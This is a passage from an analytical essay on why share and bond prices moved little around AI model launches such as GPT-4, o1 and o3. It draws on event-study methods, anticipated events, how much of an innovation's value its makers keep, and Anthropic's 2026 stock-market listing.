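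For this reason Andrews and Farboodi ran a second test on bond yields. They kept the release dates fixed and shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction, which preserves the bunching. The test needs a long stretch of data after the last release, so they dropped every release after 7 July 2025. They also drew placebo dates from lists of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, Treasury auctions and technology conferences, in case labs tend to release models near such events. The fall in long-term yields around releases that brought AGI forecasts closer remained significant against these placebos.

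Placebo dates show how wide the noise is, but they don't reduce it, and they can't remove the effect of other news that coincides with a model's release. Some placebo windows from 2023 include the banking panic, which widens the range of results that count as ordinary, but GPT-4's own window includes it too.

Dropping events is a way to check for such coincidences. Andrews and Farboodi repeated their bond estimates without each possible set of one, two or three dates, 4,525 combinations in total. Removing any single date left the results similar in size, so no single week, including the one after Silicon Valley Bank's failure, produced the bond result. Removing two or three dates left the direction unchanged for releases that brought forecasts closer, but some combinations made the results statistically insignificant.

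Repeating the analysis without certain launches is less useful when the original result is null. It can show whether one bad week hid a reaction, but each omission also reduces statistical power. Leaving GPT-4 out of the three standard launches raises the smallest detectable effect for a single share from 4% to about 5%. Dropping a few dates also can't correct a distortion that affects most of them, such as a tendency to release models when markets are calm.

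### Reporting a null result

A careful report of a null result gives the estimate, a confidence interval and the largest effect that the interval excludes. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × standard error

and contains every true effect that a 5% test would not reject. Suppose a share with daily noise of 2.5% has an abnormal return of 0.5% on one launch day. The interval runs from −4.4% to +5.4%. The honest summary is that the data exclude a gain of more than 5.4%, which for a $5 trillion company is $270 billion. If 0.5% were instead the average over thirty independent launches, the interval would run from −0.4% to +1.4%.

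MacKinlay's study of company earnings has a much more informative null result, estimated far more precisely than in any AI study. For the 173 announcements in which profits roughly matched forecasts, the average abnormal return was −0.09%, with a standard error of 0.10%. The confidence interval runs from −0.28% to +0.10%, so any average effect was tiny.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski compared shares with high and low AI exposure around frontier releases and found a statistically insignificant three-factor gap of 0.73%. The standard error is about 0.53%, so the 95% interval runs from −0.3% to +1.8%. A true gap of 1.4% fits these data about as well as a gap of zero.

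The same study also shows a way around the shortage of launches. MacKinlay suggests adding events, shortening the window and testing more specific predictions. Researchers can't create more leaps like o3, but they can predict which companies should gain and which should lose. Kothari and Warner note that comparing companies in this way is worthwhile even when the average effect is zero.

### What the three launches could have ruled out

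The S&P 500 rose by an average of 1.2% on the three launch days, about 1.1% more than on an ordinary day in 2024. With daily noise of 1%, the 95% interval for that extra gain runs from just below zero to 2.2%. With noise of 0.8%, which is plausible for calm periods, the interval excludes zero. So the three days were unusually good for the index, and the reason to doubt that the models caused the gains is the other news on those days, not the size of the gains.

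The upper end of the interval is too low for investors to have newly concluded on these days that the average new model made American companies 5% or 10% more valuable. A 5% gain could be hidden inside a 1.2% rise only if other news had lowered prices by nearly 4% on average, but the Associated Press described mostly favourable news on all three days.

A gain of 1% per launch remains possible. The S&P 500 companies were worth roughly $50 trillion in total at the end of 2024, so 1% would have been about $500 billion. For a single company such as Nvidia, three launch days are too few to rule out even an average effect of 2% or 3%.

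Suppose, as an invented example, that investors think AGI within a few years would make listed companies worth 50% more, and that they initially give it a low probability. A launch that raises that probability by 10 percentage points should lift the index by about 5%, and one that raises it by 2 points should lift the index by about 1%. Price moves around the three launches rule out an average gain of 5%, but not one of 1%.

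If thirty releases each raised the probability by one percentage point, it would rise by 30 points in about three years. Each release would move the index by only about 0.5%, roughly the smallest move that thirty one-day windows can reliably detect. These figures assume that nothing else, such as a rise in interest rates, offset the gain.

Launch-day returns are even weaker evidence of how probable investors already thought AGI was. If the launch didn't change their estimate, prices would stay the same whether investors had put the chance at 1% or 40%.

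## Expected advances that were already in the price

A large advance can have little effect on a company's share price if investors expected it. In the earlier example, a company was worth $110 a share with a working model and $100 without one, and investors put the chance of success at 80%. A successful launch therefore added only $2 to the share price, a fifth of the model's $10 value.

### The reaction to a partly expected event

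The example follows from a general formula. Let V₁ be the share's value if the model works, V₀ its value if the model fails, and p the probability that investors give to success. Before the launch the share trades at

price before = p × V₁ + (1 − p) × V₀

Success moves the price from there to V₁, and failure moves it to V₀. Hence

gain from success = (1 − p) × (V₁ − V₀)

loss from failure = p × (V₁ − V₀)

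The loss is p/(1 − p) times as large as the gain. When p is 80%, success adds $2 and failure subtracts $8. The table shows how the two reactions change with p, with a successful model's value fixed at $10 a share.

| Chance of success | Price before | Change on success | Change on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $102.00 | +7.8% | −2.0% |
| 50% | $105.00 | +4.8% | −4.8% |
| 80% | $108.00 | +1.9% | −7.4% |
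| 95% | $109.50 | +0.5% | −8.7% |

A researcher who knows p can work backwards from the price change to the full value of the event:

full effect = price change / (1 − p)

If investors had thought success 80% likely, a $2 gain implies a full effect of $10. This estimate depends heavily on the probability they assigned. The same gain would imply a full effect of $4 if they had thought success 50% likely, and $40 if they had thought it 95% likely.

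*Partially anticipated events* (Malatesta and Thompson, 1985) models how share prices react to events that investors partly expect, and applies the model to corporate acquisitions. AI model launches are an extreme case of such events because labs release new models every few months. Investors who price shares in a lab's partner or supplier already expect better models, so each launch only removes the remaining doubt about one of them.

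### Whether disappointments hurt more than successes help

The formula also gives a way to test whether prices barely moved at successful launches because investors were nearly certain of success. If so, the occasional failure should have caused a large fall. With thirty launches and an 80% chance of success each time, about six should have failed, and each failure should have lowered the share price four times as much as a success raised it.

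Andrews and Farboodi's average share-price paths show no such falls. Around the 13 releases after which forecasters expected general AI later, the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved as they did around random dates. But Metaculus also asks whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, and that probability fell around only one of the 13 releases, rose around three and stayed flat around nine. It gained 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 points around the 17 better releases. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that the "bad" releases were, on average, just less good than the others.

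Corporate bonds did react more to the weaker releases. The corporate bond spread, which is the extra yield investors demand for lending to companies instead of the government, widened significantly around the 13 weaker releases. It narrowed only slightly, and not significantly, around the 17 stronger ones. This asymmetry was predicted, but bonds tend to show it anyway, because a lender can lose most of a loan but never gets back more than the promised amount. This is also one result among about ten kinds of financial data that Andrews and Farboodi examined.

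Any list of releases may leave out the worst failures. A lab that is unhappy with a model can delay it, give it a more modest name or never release it. Investors then learn the bad news on some other date, from a missed deadline or a press report, so a study of release dates would record the small gains but miss the large losses.

Anticipation doesn't always produce an asymmetry. The formula assumes that a model either works or doesn't. If investors instead expect a benchmark score of 70% and think 65% and 75% equally likely, a good result should raise the price about as much as a bad one lowers it. Company earnings are closer to this case, and in MacKinlay's study prices rose after good surprises about as much as they fell after bad ones. So the absence of large falls is evidence that investors weren't nearly certain of an all-or-nothing success, but it isn't evidence against their having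 expected roughly what they got.

### What investors could have known before each launch

Investors had unusually good information about GPT-4 before it launched. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and had more than 50 outside experts test it for risks. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, amid press reports that it ran on GPT-4. On 9 March a Microsoft executive in Germany said publicly that GPT-4 would arrive the following week. When it launched on 14 March, Microsoft confirmed that the Bing chatbot had run on GPT-4 from the start, which meant people outside OpenAI had been using an early version for five weeks. The benchmark scores and OpenAI's prices for developers were new, but Microsoft's shareholders could have priced in much of the model's value in February.

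That matters for event studies because 7 February was 24 trading days before the GPT-4 launch. A window that opens 15 trading days before the launch misses it, while one that opens 30 trading days before includes it. But Google had announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February, a date also on Andrews and Farboodi's list, so their regression would have to split any reaction to the new Bing between the Bard announcement and the GPT-4 launch.

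The press gave investors less information before the release of o1. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was developing better reasoning under the codename Strawberry, and by early September other reports put the release only weeks away. Investors could learn from these reports that a reasoning model existed and roughly when it would appear, but not how far o1-preview would outdo GPT-4o in mathematics and programming. The model's existence was probably priced in to some degree, but its performance could still have been a surprise.

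OpenAI had published the full o1's scores in September, so investors could guess that a stronger model such as o3 would follow. They could also anticipate the date, because o3 came on the last of twelve days of scheduled announcements. But the size of the jump on ARC-AGI surprised even the people who run the benchmark, and many people had been saying in the preceding weeks that progress was slowing. Investors who believed them should have seen o3 as very good news. Anticipation therefore explains the quiet reaction to o3 less well than it explains the reaction to GPT-4.

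Some outsiders also try models before the public does. The American and British AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, tested o1 before its release, and the business professor Ethan Mollick had early access to Google's Gemini Advanced. Early access affects share prices only if testers trade or talk to someone who does, and labs usually require them to keep quiet. Bing is better evidence that investors anticipated an advance, because ordinary users could judge the model for themselves and discuss it openly.

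### Prices that moved early

Event studies need an assumption about how early investors can react. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025) formally assumes that the event has no effect on returns more than δ days before it happens, where the researcher knows δ. If investors react earlier than that, the estimate is biased. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects in High-Frequency Event Studies* (2024) shows that a leak before an interest-rate announcement makes the measured reaction too small, because part of the price change has already happened. One remedy is to measure the price change over a wider window.

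The right δ for an AI model is hard to choose. It would be about five trading days for GPT-4.5 if the news leaked through METR's early access, 24 for GPT-4 if investors learned about it from Bing, and more than 40 for o1 if they learned about it from the July reports on Strawberry. A window long enough for all three would include so much unrelated price movement that only an enormous effect could be detected.

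Government bonds did move early. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, long-term yields follow their placebo average until 10 to 15 trading days before a release, then start to fall. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, changes this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release, and about 13% of the time in a window of 30. Both findings fit a brief reaction that begins two or three weeks before the release.

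Early access of the kind METR had can't explain all of that, because yields began to move a week or two before METR received its model. Rumours or longer testing periods for other models could explain the earlier movement. The regression may also not have fully separated the effects of neighbouring releases, since in 2025 the weeks before one release were often the weeks after another.

The S&P 500 and Nvidia show no comparable movement in the three weeks before a release. If investors priced these models into the whole market, they must have done so mostly before the six-week run-up began, or so gradually that the effect looks like ordinary growth.

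The gap in returns between the companies most and least exposed to AI began to open before launch. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski also tracked both groups from five trading days before each release to ten days after it. Around releases from the leading labs, the gap grew to about 3.5% and levelled off roughly five days after launch. Only 1.7 points of that arose between launch day and the fifth day after it, so about half of the gap was already there when the model came out. In a week without such a release, the gap would have grown by only 0.34%.

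Releases by other companies led to a total gap of about 2%, with little movement beforehand. That difference fits anticipation, because journalists and investors follow rumours about OpenAI or Google much more closely than rumours about smaller developers. But the 3.5% is not adjusted for other characteristics of the two groups, and similar adjustments removed about half of the post-launch gap. Leading labs also sometimes release models within days of each other, so one model's run-up includes the reaction to another.

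In weeks without a release by a leading lab, the most exposed companies still beat the least exposed by an average of 0.34%, compared with 0.60% a week over the whole 108-week sample. At most 29 weeks contained a release, so the other weeks account for at least 40% of the total difference. Investors may have been learning about AI continuously from contracts, spending plans and their own use of the models, in which case much of the price change would come between launches. But the three economists point out that the steady gain could also be a risk premium, the extra return investors require for holding shares that would suffer if AI disappointed. Shares would earn that premium every week even if investors learned nothing new about AI.

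### Rumours and news about ordinary companies

Far more data exist on company news in general. In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 4.57 million articles about some 3,000 American shares by type of event. They measured abnormal returns in the direction of the news, counting a fall on bad news as positive. On average, the shares moved 0.58% in that direction between five trading days before publication and the close of publication day. Twenty trading days later, that move had shrunk to 0.20%.

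Launches are an exception among the 17 kinds of news they distinguish. The first column of the table covers the day of publication and the five trading days before it.

| Kind of news | Five days before, plus the day | Publication day alone |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | +1.41% | +0.42% |
| Analysts' recommendations and targets | +1.12% | +0.22% |
| Mergers and acquisitions | +0.17% | +0.04% |
| Partnerships and customers | +0.08% | +0.05% |
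| Product launches | −0.03% | +0.03% |

On average, the share prices of companies launching new products did not move in the week before the launch or on the day. If investors had priced the launches in during that week, the first column should show a gain. They may have done so earlier, but most of the 101,425 launches in the sample were probably too minor to affect a company's value. The average is therefore weak evidence about a model like GPT-4, though it does show that a flat price on launch day is normal.

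Rumours are more like the Strawberry case. Across all kinds of news, shares moved 0.36% in the rumour's direction on the day it appeared, but only 0.01% on the day of the next regular report of the same kind. For 2,316 rumours about product launches, shares gained 0.13% on the day of the rumour and another 0.12% before the news, then lost 0.08% when the news came. These figures are approximate because the report that followed a rumour was not always about the same product.

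Some of the apparent anticipation comes from journalists writing about price moves that have already happened. When Kargarzadeh and colleagues kept only the first report of each story, the gain before earnings news shrank from 1.41% to 1.02%. The type of publisher mattered more. Shares had moved about 1% before articles on sites aimed at private investors, but not at all before announcements on press wires, where companies publish their own news. An AI lab's launch announcement is more like a press-wire release than commentary on a rising share. The study is therefore better evidence for the saying about rumours than for a general rule that prices move before announcements.

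### Using forecasts to measure the surprise

The surest way to find out how much investors expected is to observe a probability directly. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, used prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. The researcher can then divide any change in the share price by the change in probability over the same period:

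full effect = price change / (probability after − probability before)

On the afternoon of the 2004 American presidential election, leaked exit polls seemed to favour John Kerry. The market's probability that George W. Bush would win fell by about 30 percentage points in two hours, and the S&P 500 fell by 0.7%. Dividing 0.7% by 0.3 implies that the index was worth 2.3% more under Bush than under Kerry. That night, as the votes came in, Bush's probability rose by 65 points and S&P 500 futures rose by 1.3%, which implies a difference of 2.0%. The average over every half hour was 2.1%.

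Without the prediction market, a researcher would have had to guess both the event window and Bush's initial chances. Snowberg and colleagues tried nine reasonable windows with initial probabilities of 30%, 50% and 90%. The 27 estimates ranged from −7.5% to +12.8%.

Studying more elections doesn't solve the problem if the researcher still guesses the probabilities. For the presidential elections from 1928 to 1996, assuming a 50% chance each time gives an average share price gain of 1.3% from a Republican victory, with a standard error of 0.9%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using betting odds instead raises the estimate to 3.0%, with a standard error of 1.2%, which is significant. The 50% assumption hid a real effect because it treated landslides and upsets as equally surprising.

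Averaging over AI releases can mislead in the same way because it gives GPT-4 and a routine update equal weight. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked all 30 releases by how far the forecast date of general AI moved, and compared that ranking with one based on the change in bond yields. For ten-year inflation-protected bonds, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 over 15 trading days on either side of a release, where 1 would mean an identical order. Yields tended to fall more around releases that brought the forecast date further forward. Over 30 days, the correlation dropped to 0.22 and was no longer significant. The same comparison for AI-exposed shares would be a good test of whether their prices respond to surprises rather than to launches in general.

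Metaculus is a rougher gauge than an election market. Its forecasters don't bet money, and Andrews and Farboodi expect them to update more slowly than investors do. A change in its forecasts over 30 trading days also reflects everything else that happened in AI during those weeks. Few people answer the questions closest to shareholders' interests. More than 1,900 took part in the question on general AI, but only 144 forecast when the world economy will grow by more than 30% in a single year. A better gauge for o3 would have been a betting contract that paid out if any model scored above 75% on ARC-AGI by the end of 2024.

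Metaculus forecasters' probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose steeply in the first half of 2022 and again after ChatGPT appeared, and it has stood above 95% since autumn 2023. No release in Andrews and Farboodi's sample lowered it by much. If investors agreed, o1 and o3 could hardly have made them more confident that human-level AI would arrive before 2040.

Suppose that human-level AI before 2040 would make listed companies worth 50% more. If investors thought AI that soon was 95% likely, shares worth 100 without it would trade at 147.5. A breakthrough that removed all doubt would raise them to 150, a gain of 1.7%, which is not unusual for a single day.

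The date still matters. If investors are certain that the same gain will come in ten years and discount it by 5% a year, it is worth 30.7 today. If they see a new model and become certain that the gain will come in nine years, its value rises to 32.2 and the share price rises by 1.2%. A leap that shortened timelines by several years should therefore move prices noticeably, even if investors had never doubted that human-level AI was coming.

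Both calculations depend on investors sharing the forecasters' view. The 95% figure isn't evidence that they do, because it measures the opinion of people who choose to forecast AI on a website. An investor could also accept the forecast and still doubt that shareholders would gain anything like 50%.

### Priced in when, and as what

The main objection to this explanation is that it can account for any result, because a price rise at a launch can be attributed to surprise and the absence of one to what investors already knew. Testing the explanation requires specifying what investors expected and when the price rose to reflect it. People who call a launch "priced in" may mean at least three different things.

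Share prices may have barely moved because investors already expected the next model. There is reasonably good evidence for this: users could try GPT-4 in Bing, the press wrote about Strawberry, and the gap between exposed and unexposed companies' shares began to open in the week before leading labs' releases. The last finding could have turned out otherwise, because it tests a prediction about which shares should gain and when.

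The small price moves may instead mean that investors expected the revenue. An investor who already assumes that Nvidia's customers will keep buying chips for larger models has no reason to revalue the company when one of those models appears. In that case, the price should have risen when investors raised their sales forecasts, and it should fall when orders disappoint, even if the models keep improving. A study of price changes around launch dates would miss both moves.

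Or they may mean that investors had priced in transformative AI. This claim matters most for AGI timelines but has the least support from share prices. If investors saw a 40% chance of an outcome that would add 50% to the value of listed companies, that would raise the market by 20%. But the S&P 500 gained 17% in the first eight and a half months of 2024 alone, and profits, interest rates and ordinary optimism all affect its level. The index could therefore include a 20% premium for transformative AI, or none, without anyone being able to tell which.

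Evidence that investors expected a stronger model doesn't show that they expected transformative AI soon. An investor might have been 95% sure that OpenAI would release a much stronger model within a year, and still have thought transformative AI very unlikely within ten.

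## Capabilities that bring little profit to listed companies

Even an advance that surprises everyone moves share prices only if it changes what shareholders expect to earn. Customers may not yet want to pay for the new ability, or private companies or customers may get most of the benefit. Some listed companies may also gain while others lose about as much.

### Results that nobody could yet buy

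OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not put it on sale until 16 April 2025, almost four months later. The model's best ARC-AGI result had cost about $4,560 per puzzle, roughly 900 times what a person would charge, and even the cheaper setting cost five times as much as a person.

The day after OpenAI announced o3, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) called it "insanely expensive" in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo* and wrote that he was struggling to understand the economics. He also doubted that the results would carry over to paid work, because OpenAI had chosen what to show, almost all of it mathematics, coding and puzzles, and he saw no evidence that o3 would be reliable on open-ended tasks. He added that, as far as he knew, the public still could not try the GPT-4o tutor that OpenAI had demonstrated in May 2024.

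These objections apply much less to the other two launches, GPT-4 and o1-preview. Paying ChatGPT users could try both models on launch day, although OpenAI at first limited them to 30 o1-preview messages a week.

Even for o3, the lack of a product only partly explains why share prices barely moved. At a discount rate of 5%, a four-month wait lowers the value of future profits by 1.6%. The model's high cost matters more, but only if investors expected it to last.

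The cost fell quickly. OpenAI cut o3's price for developers by 80% in June 2025. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per puzzle. That was about 1/390 of the cost of o3's best run a year earlier, and a little over twice the cost of a person.

Use also grew. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* tracks agentic requests on OpenRouter, in which a model calls outside tools while working through a multi-step task. These requests grew from almost none of the text processed in 2024 to roughly half by April 2026. Their share of spending grew more slowly because the price per unit of text fell. OpenRouter attracts many developers, so the proportion among ordinary users was probably lower.

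Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and much of the latter came from customers who use its models for coding, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026). Marcus was right that o3 made little commercial sense when OpenAI announced it, but the cost problem was temporary. An investor who foresaw this in December 2024 would have wanted shares in the labs, but the two leading ones were not publicly listed.

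### Gains for private owners and customers

OpenAI and Anthropic were private during all three standard launches. The listed companies that owned stakes in them or supplied them were so large that a lab's gains hardly affected their value.

OpenAI raised money in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. Microsoft, its biggest backer, was then worth a little over $3 trillion. If o3 made OpenAI 10% more valuable and Microsoft had a claim on half of the gain, Microsoft's shareholders would have gained about $8 billion, or roughly 0.25% of the company's value. That is far less than a test on a single launch can reliably detect.

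Anthropic's funding rounds show how much value can build up outside the stock market. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic's $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI*, 2026) and at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. It took in roughly $180 billion of new money in between, so its existing owners gained something like $900 billion. Those owners included Google and Amazon, so part of the gain reached listed companies, but over nine months rather than on the day of any one launch.

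Suppliers can also profit without owning a stake. Nvidia and Microsoft promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed in the same deal to buy about $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Much of what the labs and cloud companies spend on computing goes to Nvidia, but a better model may lead only to orders that Nvidia's investors already expected.

An advance by a private company can even lower a stock index. If a new OpenAI model takes customers from Google, the S&P 500 reflects Google's loss but not OpenAI's gain.

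Competition can leave AI companies with modest profits whether or not they are listed. The economist Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the 2023 essay on interest rates, told Roytburg that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could make them resemble Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are less profitable than Google or Apple. A passenger with both apps can take the cheaper ride, so neither company can raise its fares much.

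Some customers already switch between AI models in this way. In the OpenRouter data, 70% of accounts use models from at least two providers, and the average account uses more than five models. These figures overstate how easily most customers switch, because people choose OpenRouter partly to have access to many models. A company that has built its software and staff training around one lab's products would find switching harder.

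### How much innovators usually keep

According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American businesses outside farming had kept about 2.2% of the benefit of the new technology they had introduced since the Second World War. Customers got nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products.

Nordhaus reached 2.2% by combining two estimates. Innovators at first keep about 7% of the yearly benefit as extra profit, and that share then shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors copy them. A simplified version of the calculation assumes that the benefit itself lasts forever. A yearly benefit of $1 is then worth 1/r today, where r is the discount rate. The innovator's part starts at a and shrinks at the yearly rate λ, so it is worth a/(r + λ). Dividing the second amount by the first gives

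share kept = a × r/(r + λ)

With a at 7%, λ at 20% and r at 9%, the innovator keeps 2.2%.

An AI advance worth $1 trillion in total would therefore bring its sellers $22 billion. Gulf News counted eleven S&P 500 companies worth at least $1 trillion each in November 2026. Together they were worth more than $20 trillion, so $22 billion is about 0.1% of their value. It is 0.04% of the roughly $50 trillion that the whole index was worth at the end of 2024.

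If the advance were instead worth $1 trillion every year, its total value at a 9% discount rate would be about $11 trillion. Sellers would receive about $240 billion of that, or 0.5% of $50 trillion. An index can gain or lose that much on an ordinary day. To raise the index by 5%, an innovation would have to be worth about $114 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

Investors don't always expect companies to keep so little. Nordhaus used an example based on the technology boom of the late 1990s, in which faster productivity growth in the "new economy" added about $75 billion a year to social value at first. If companies could keep 90% of the gains, their market value should have risen by $6 trillion, close to the actual increase between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep only 2.2%, the same advance would have justified an increase of only about $150 billion. So a real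 advance can come with a large rise in share prices if investors overestimate the share of the gains that companies will keep.

The 2.2% figure is an average over half a century of very different innovations, and the figure for AI could be higher or lower. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so the sellers should keep more of the benefit at first, but a lab's lead may last only months. If a lab kept 30% of the benefit initially and its share halved each year, it would end up with 4.6% of the total. The estimate also leaves out some gains to other listed companies. A bank in the index that uses AI to cut its costs keeps the savings until competition forces it to pass them on.

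AI that replaced most workers would be a more serious exception. Employers might then pay AI companies and the owners of computing hardware much of what they now pay in wages. Nordhaus's data include no comparable change, so his estimate is a better guide to a stronger chatbot than to transformative AI.

### Winners and losers in the same index

An index return is the weighted average of its members' returns:

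index return = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ

Here wᵢ is a company's share of the index's total value and rᵢ is its return. Suppose companies that make up 20% of the index gain 5% on news of a better model, companies that make up 50% lose 2%, and the rest don't move. The result is

(0.20 × 5%) + (0.50 × −2%) + (0.30 × 0%) = 1% − 1% = 0

If some companies in a $50 trillion index had gained $500 billion in value and others had lost the same amount, the value of a fund tracking that index would not have changed.

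Gains and losses are most likely to cancel out when one listed company takes business from another. If investors think a coding agent will win customers from software companies, they may bid up shares in the companies that supply it and sell shares in the software companies. An advance that created a lot of new profit would give shareholders as a whole a net gain, unless losses elsewhere happened to be exactly as large. Cancellation therefore explains a flat index well when AI redistributes profits, but poorly when AI greatly increases them.

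Researchers can look for these opposite movements by comparing companies with high and low exposure to AI. *Generative AI and Firm Values*, by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, does this for the release of ChatGPT. It measures each company's exposure by how much generative AI could affect its employees' work.

The Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight Two* (2026) explains the idea behind the measure, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks. O*NET, a US government database, lists the tasks in each occupation. Eisfeldt and her colleagues used a language model to judge which tasks generative AI could help with. They turned these judgments into a score for each occupation, then scored each company by its employees' occupations. An insurer with many clerks and analysts would presumably score higher than a company that mostly employs drivers.

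Over the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 5%. *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported a gap of 0.44% a day, which adds up to nearly the same amount. The S&P 500 fell by about 2% in the first ten trading days after the release, so anyone watching only the index would have missed the gap.

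The effect was stronger for companies that own more data, and it was separate from AI's effect on the products a company sells. Eisfeldt and colleagues also found that returns varied widely, both between industries and within them. On average, investors seem to have expected companies with many exposed workers to gain more from higher productivity or lower wage bills than they would lose to new competitors.

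This is one event, and the two weeks included an inflation report and an interest-rate rise by the Federal Reserve, either of which could have affected office-based companies differently from the rest. A gap of 5% also doesn't show that gains and losses cancelled. The exposed companies might have gained 5% while the others stayed flat, or the whole gap might have come from the others falling. To test for cancellation, a researcher would subtract each group's normal return from its actual return, multiply the difference by the group's weight in the index, and add the results.

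The way exposure to AI is measured also matters. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* measures it by how share prices move with AI use, then converts the results into scores for occupations. Existing measures of how easily AI could do a job explain less than 2% of the differences between those scores. Occupations heavy in analytical work tend to have negative scores, while those heavy in persuading and instructing people tend to have positive ones. By industry, retail has the most positive exposure, and health and non-durable goods have the most negative.

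A task-based ranking might therefore show little around a launch in 2025 or 2026, even if investors were moving a lot of money between winners and losers. Investors may also have changed their minds since 2022 about who the winners are.

### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that they opened at $111.50, up from an offer price of $83, and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed at $97.17.

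Estimates of Anthropic's value at that price differ because they count different shares. Gulf News put it at about $1.75 trillion, including employees' stock options and restricted shares. The figure in Bhuiyan's (2026) *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* fits a narrower count. On 3 December the shares closed at $121.04, and MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reported a market value of $1.58 trillion, which also fits the narrower count.

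Anthropic's $1.58 trillion valuation is evidence about how much of AI's value investors expect AI companies to keep. If Anthropic kept 2.2% of the value it created, that valuation would imply innovations worth about $72 trillion to society. Investors must expect AI to be enormously valuable, expect Anthropic to keep far more than innovators usually do, or some of both, though they could be wrong. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

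Anthropic's listing gives event studies a share price that should respond directly to the quality of one lab's models. A 10% increase in Anthropic's value now appears as a 10% rise in its own shares, instead of a rise of a small fraction of a percent in the shares of Google or Microsoft.

Anthropic's share price will take time to become useful for this purpose. The market model in MacKinlay's earnings study needs 250 trading days of earlier returns, which Anthropic won't have until about November 2027. New shares also tend to be volatile. If Anthropic's daily noise were 5%, twice the figure for a typical large technology share, a launch would have to move the price by 14% for a test to detect the effect reliably.

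On 30 November, in its first big announcement as a listed company, Anthropic said that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose by roughly 7% when trading opened. A delay should reduce near-term profits, so the rise might mean that investors cared more about lower risk. But it is difficult to interpret, because unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption also circulated that weekend.

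But the shares had gained about 11% the previous Friday and were up more than 3% before the market opened on Monday, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). MSCI was about to add Anthropic to its large-company indices, which obliges funds that track those indices to buy the shares. The price rose by nearly 50% in the six trading days to 3 December, an average of about 7% a day, so a 7% jump was ordinary for that week.

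Broad indices still only partly include the leading AI developers. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December 2026, but Gulf News noted that it was not yet in the S&P 500. Anthropic (2026) lists seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. Those purchases were only about 2.4% of the company on the narrower count. OpenAI remains private and plans to list in 2027.

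### How this differs from "priced in"

If share prices stay still only because investors expected a launch, a surprising launch should move the index. But even a large surprise should barely move it if listed companies get little of the profit. o3 fits the second explanation better, because investors had less reason to expect its results than GPT-4's. The S&P 500 and Nvidia were also flat on average around the releases that brought forecasts of AGI closer, which fits the second explanation too, although those tests could have missed a reaction of a few percent.

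The two explanations also have different implications for disappointing models. If listed companies had little to gain from a model, their shareholders should lose little if it disappoints, which fits the absence of large falls in share prices around the weaker releases.

A launch that investors fully expected should change neither the index nor companies' share prices relative to each other, whereas one that shifts profits between companies should make their share prices diverge, as happened after OpenAI released Astra. The gap between exposed and unexposed companies around frontier releases supports the idea that launches shift profits, but about half of the unadjusted gap had opened before launch day, so anticipation probably plays a part too.

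If share prices barely moved because more capable models bring listed companies little profit, then price cuts, large contracts and changes in customers' spending should move AI companies' shares more than record benchmark scores do. To test this, a study would need to date both kinds of news and measure how much each item surprised investors, who anticipate contracts as well as benchmark scores.

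Anthropic's shares could eventually provide the most direct evidence. If they rise strongly after an unexpectedly good Claude model while the S&P 500 stays flat, investors must expect the profits to go mainly to the lab. If Anthropic's shares hardly move either, the labs' private ownership doesn't explain why share prices barely moved in 2023 and 2024. A fall in Anthropic's shares after an unexpectedly good OpenAI model would suggest that investors see the labs as competing for the same customers, as Uber and Lyft do, while a rise would suggest that they take a rival's success as a sign of a larger market for everyone.

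## AI news that did move share prices

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost 17.0% of its market value, a week after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. The loss was about $590 billion, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). In February 2026, shares in software and data companies fell steeply after Anthropic launched products that do office work. That July, shares in the Chinese lab Zhipu fell by more than a third in two days after its rival Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3. Investors do trade on some AI news, and the news behind these falls differed from the news at the launches of GPT-4, o1 and o3.

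### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

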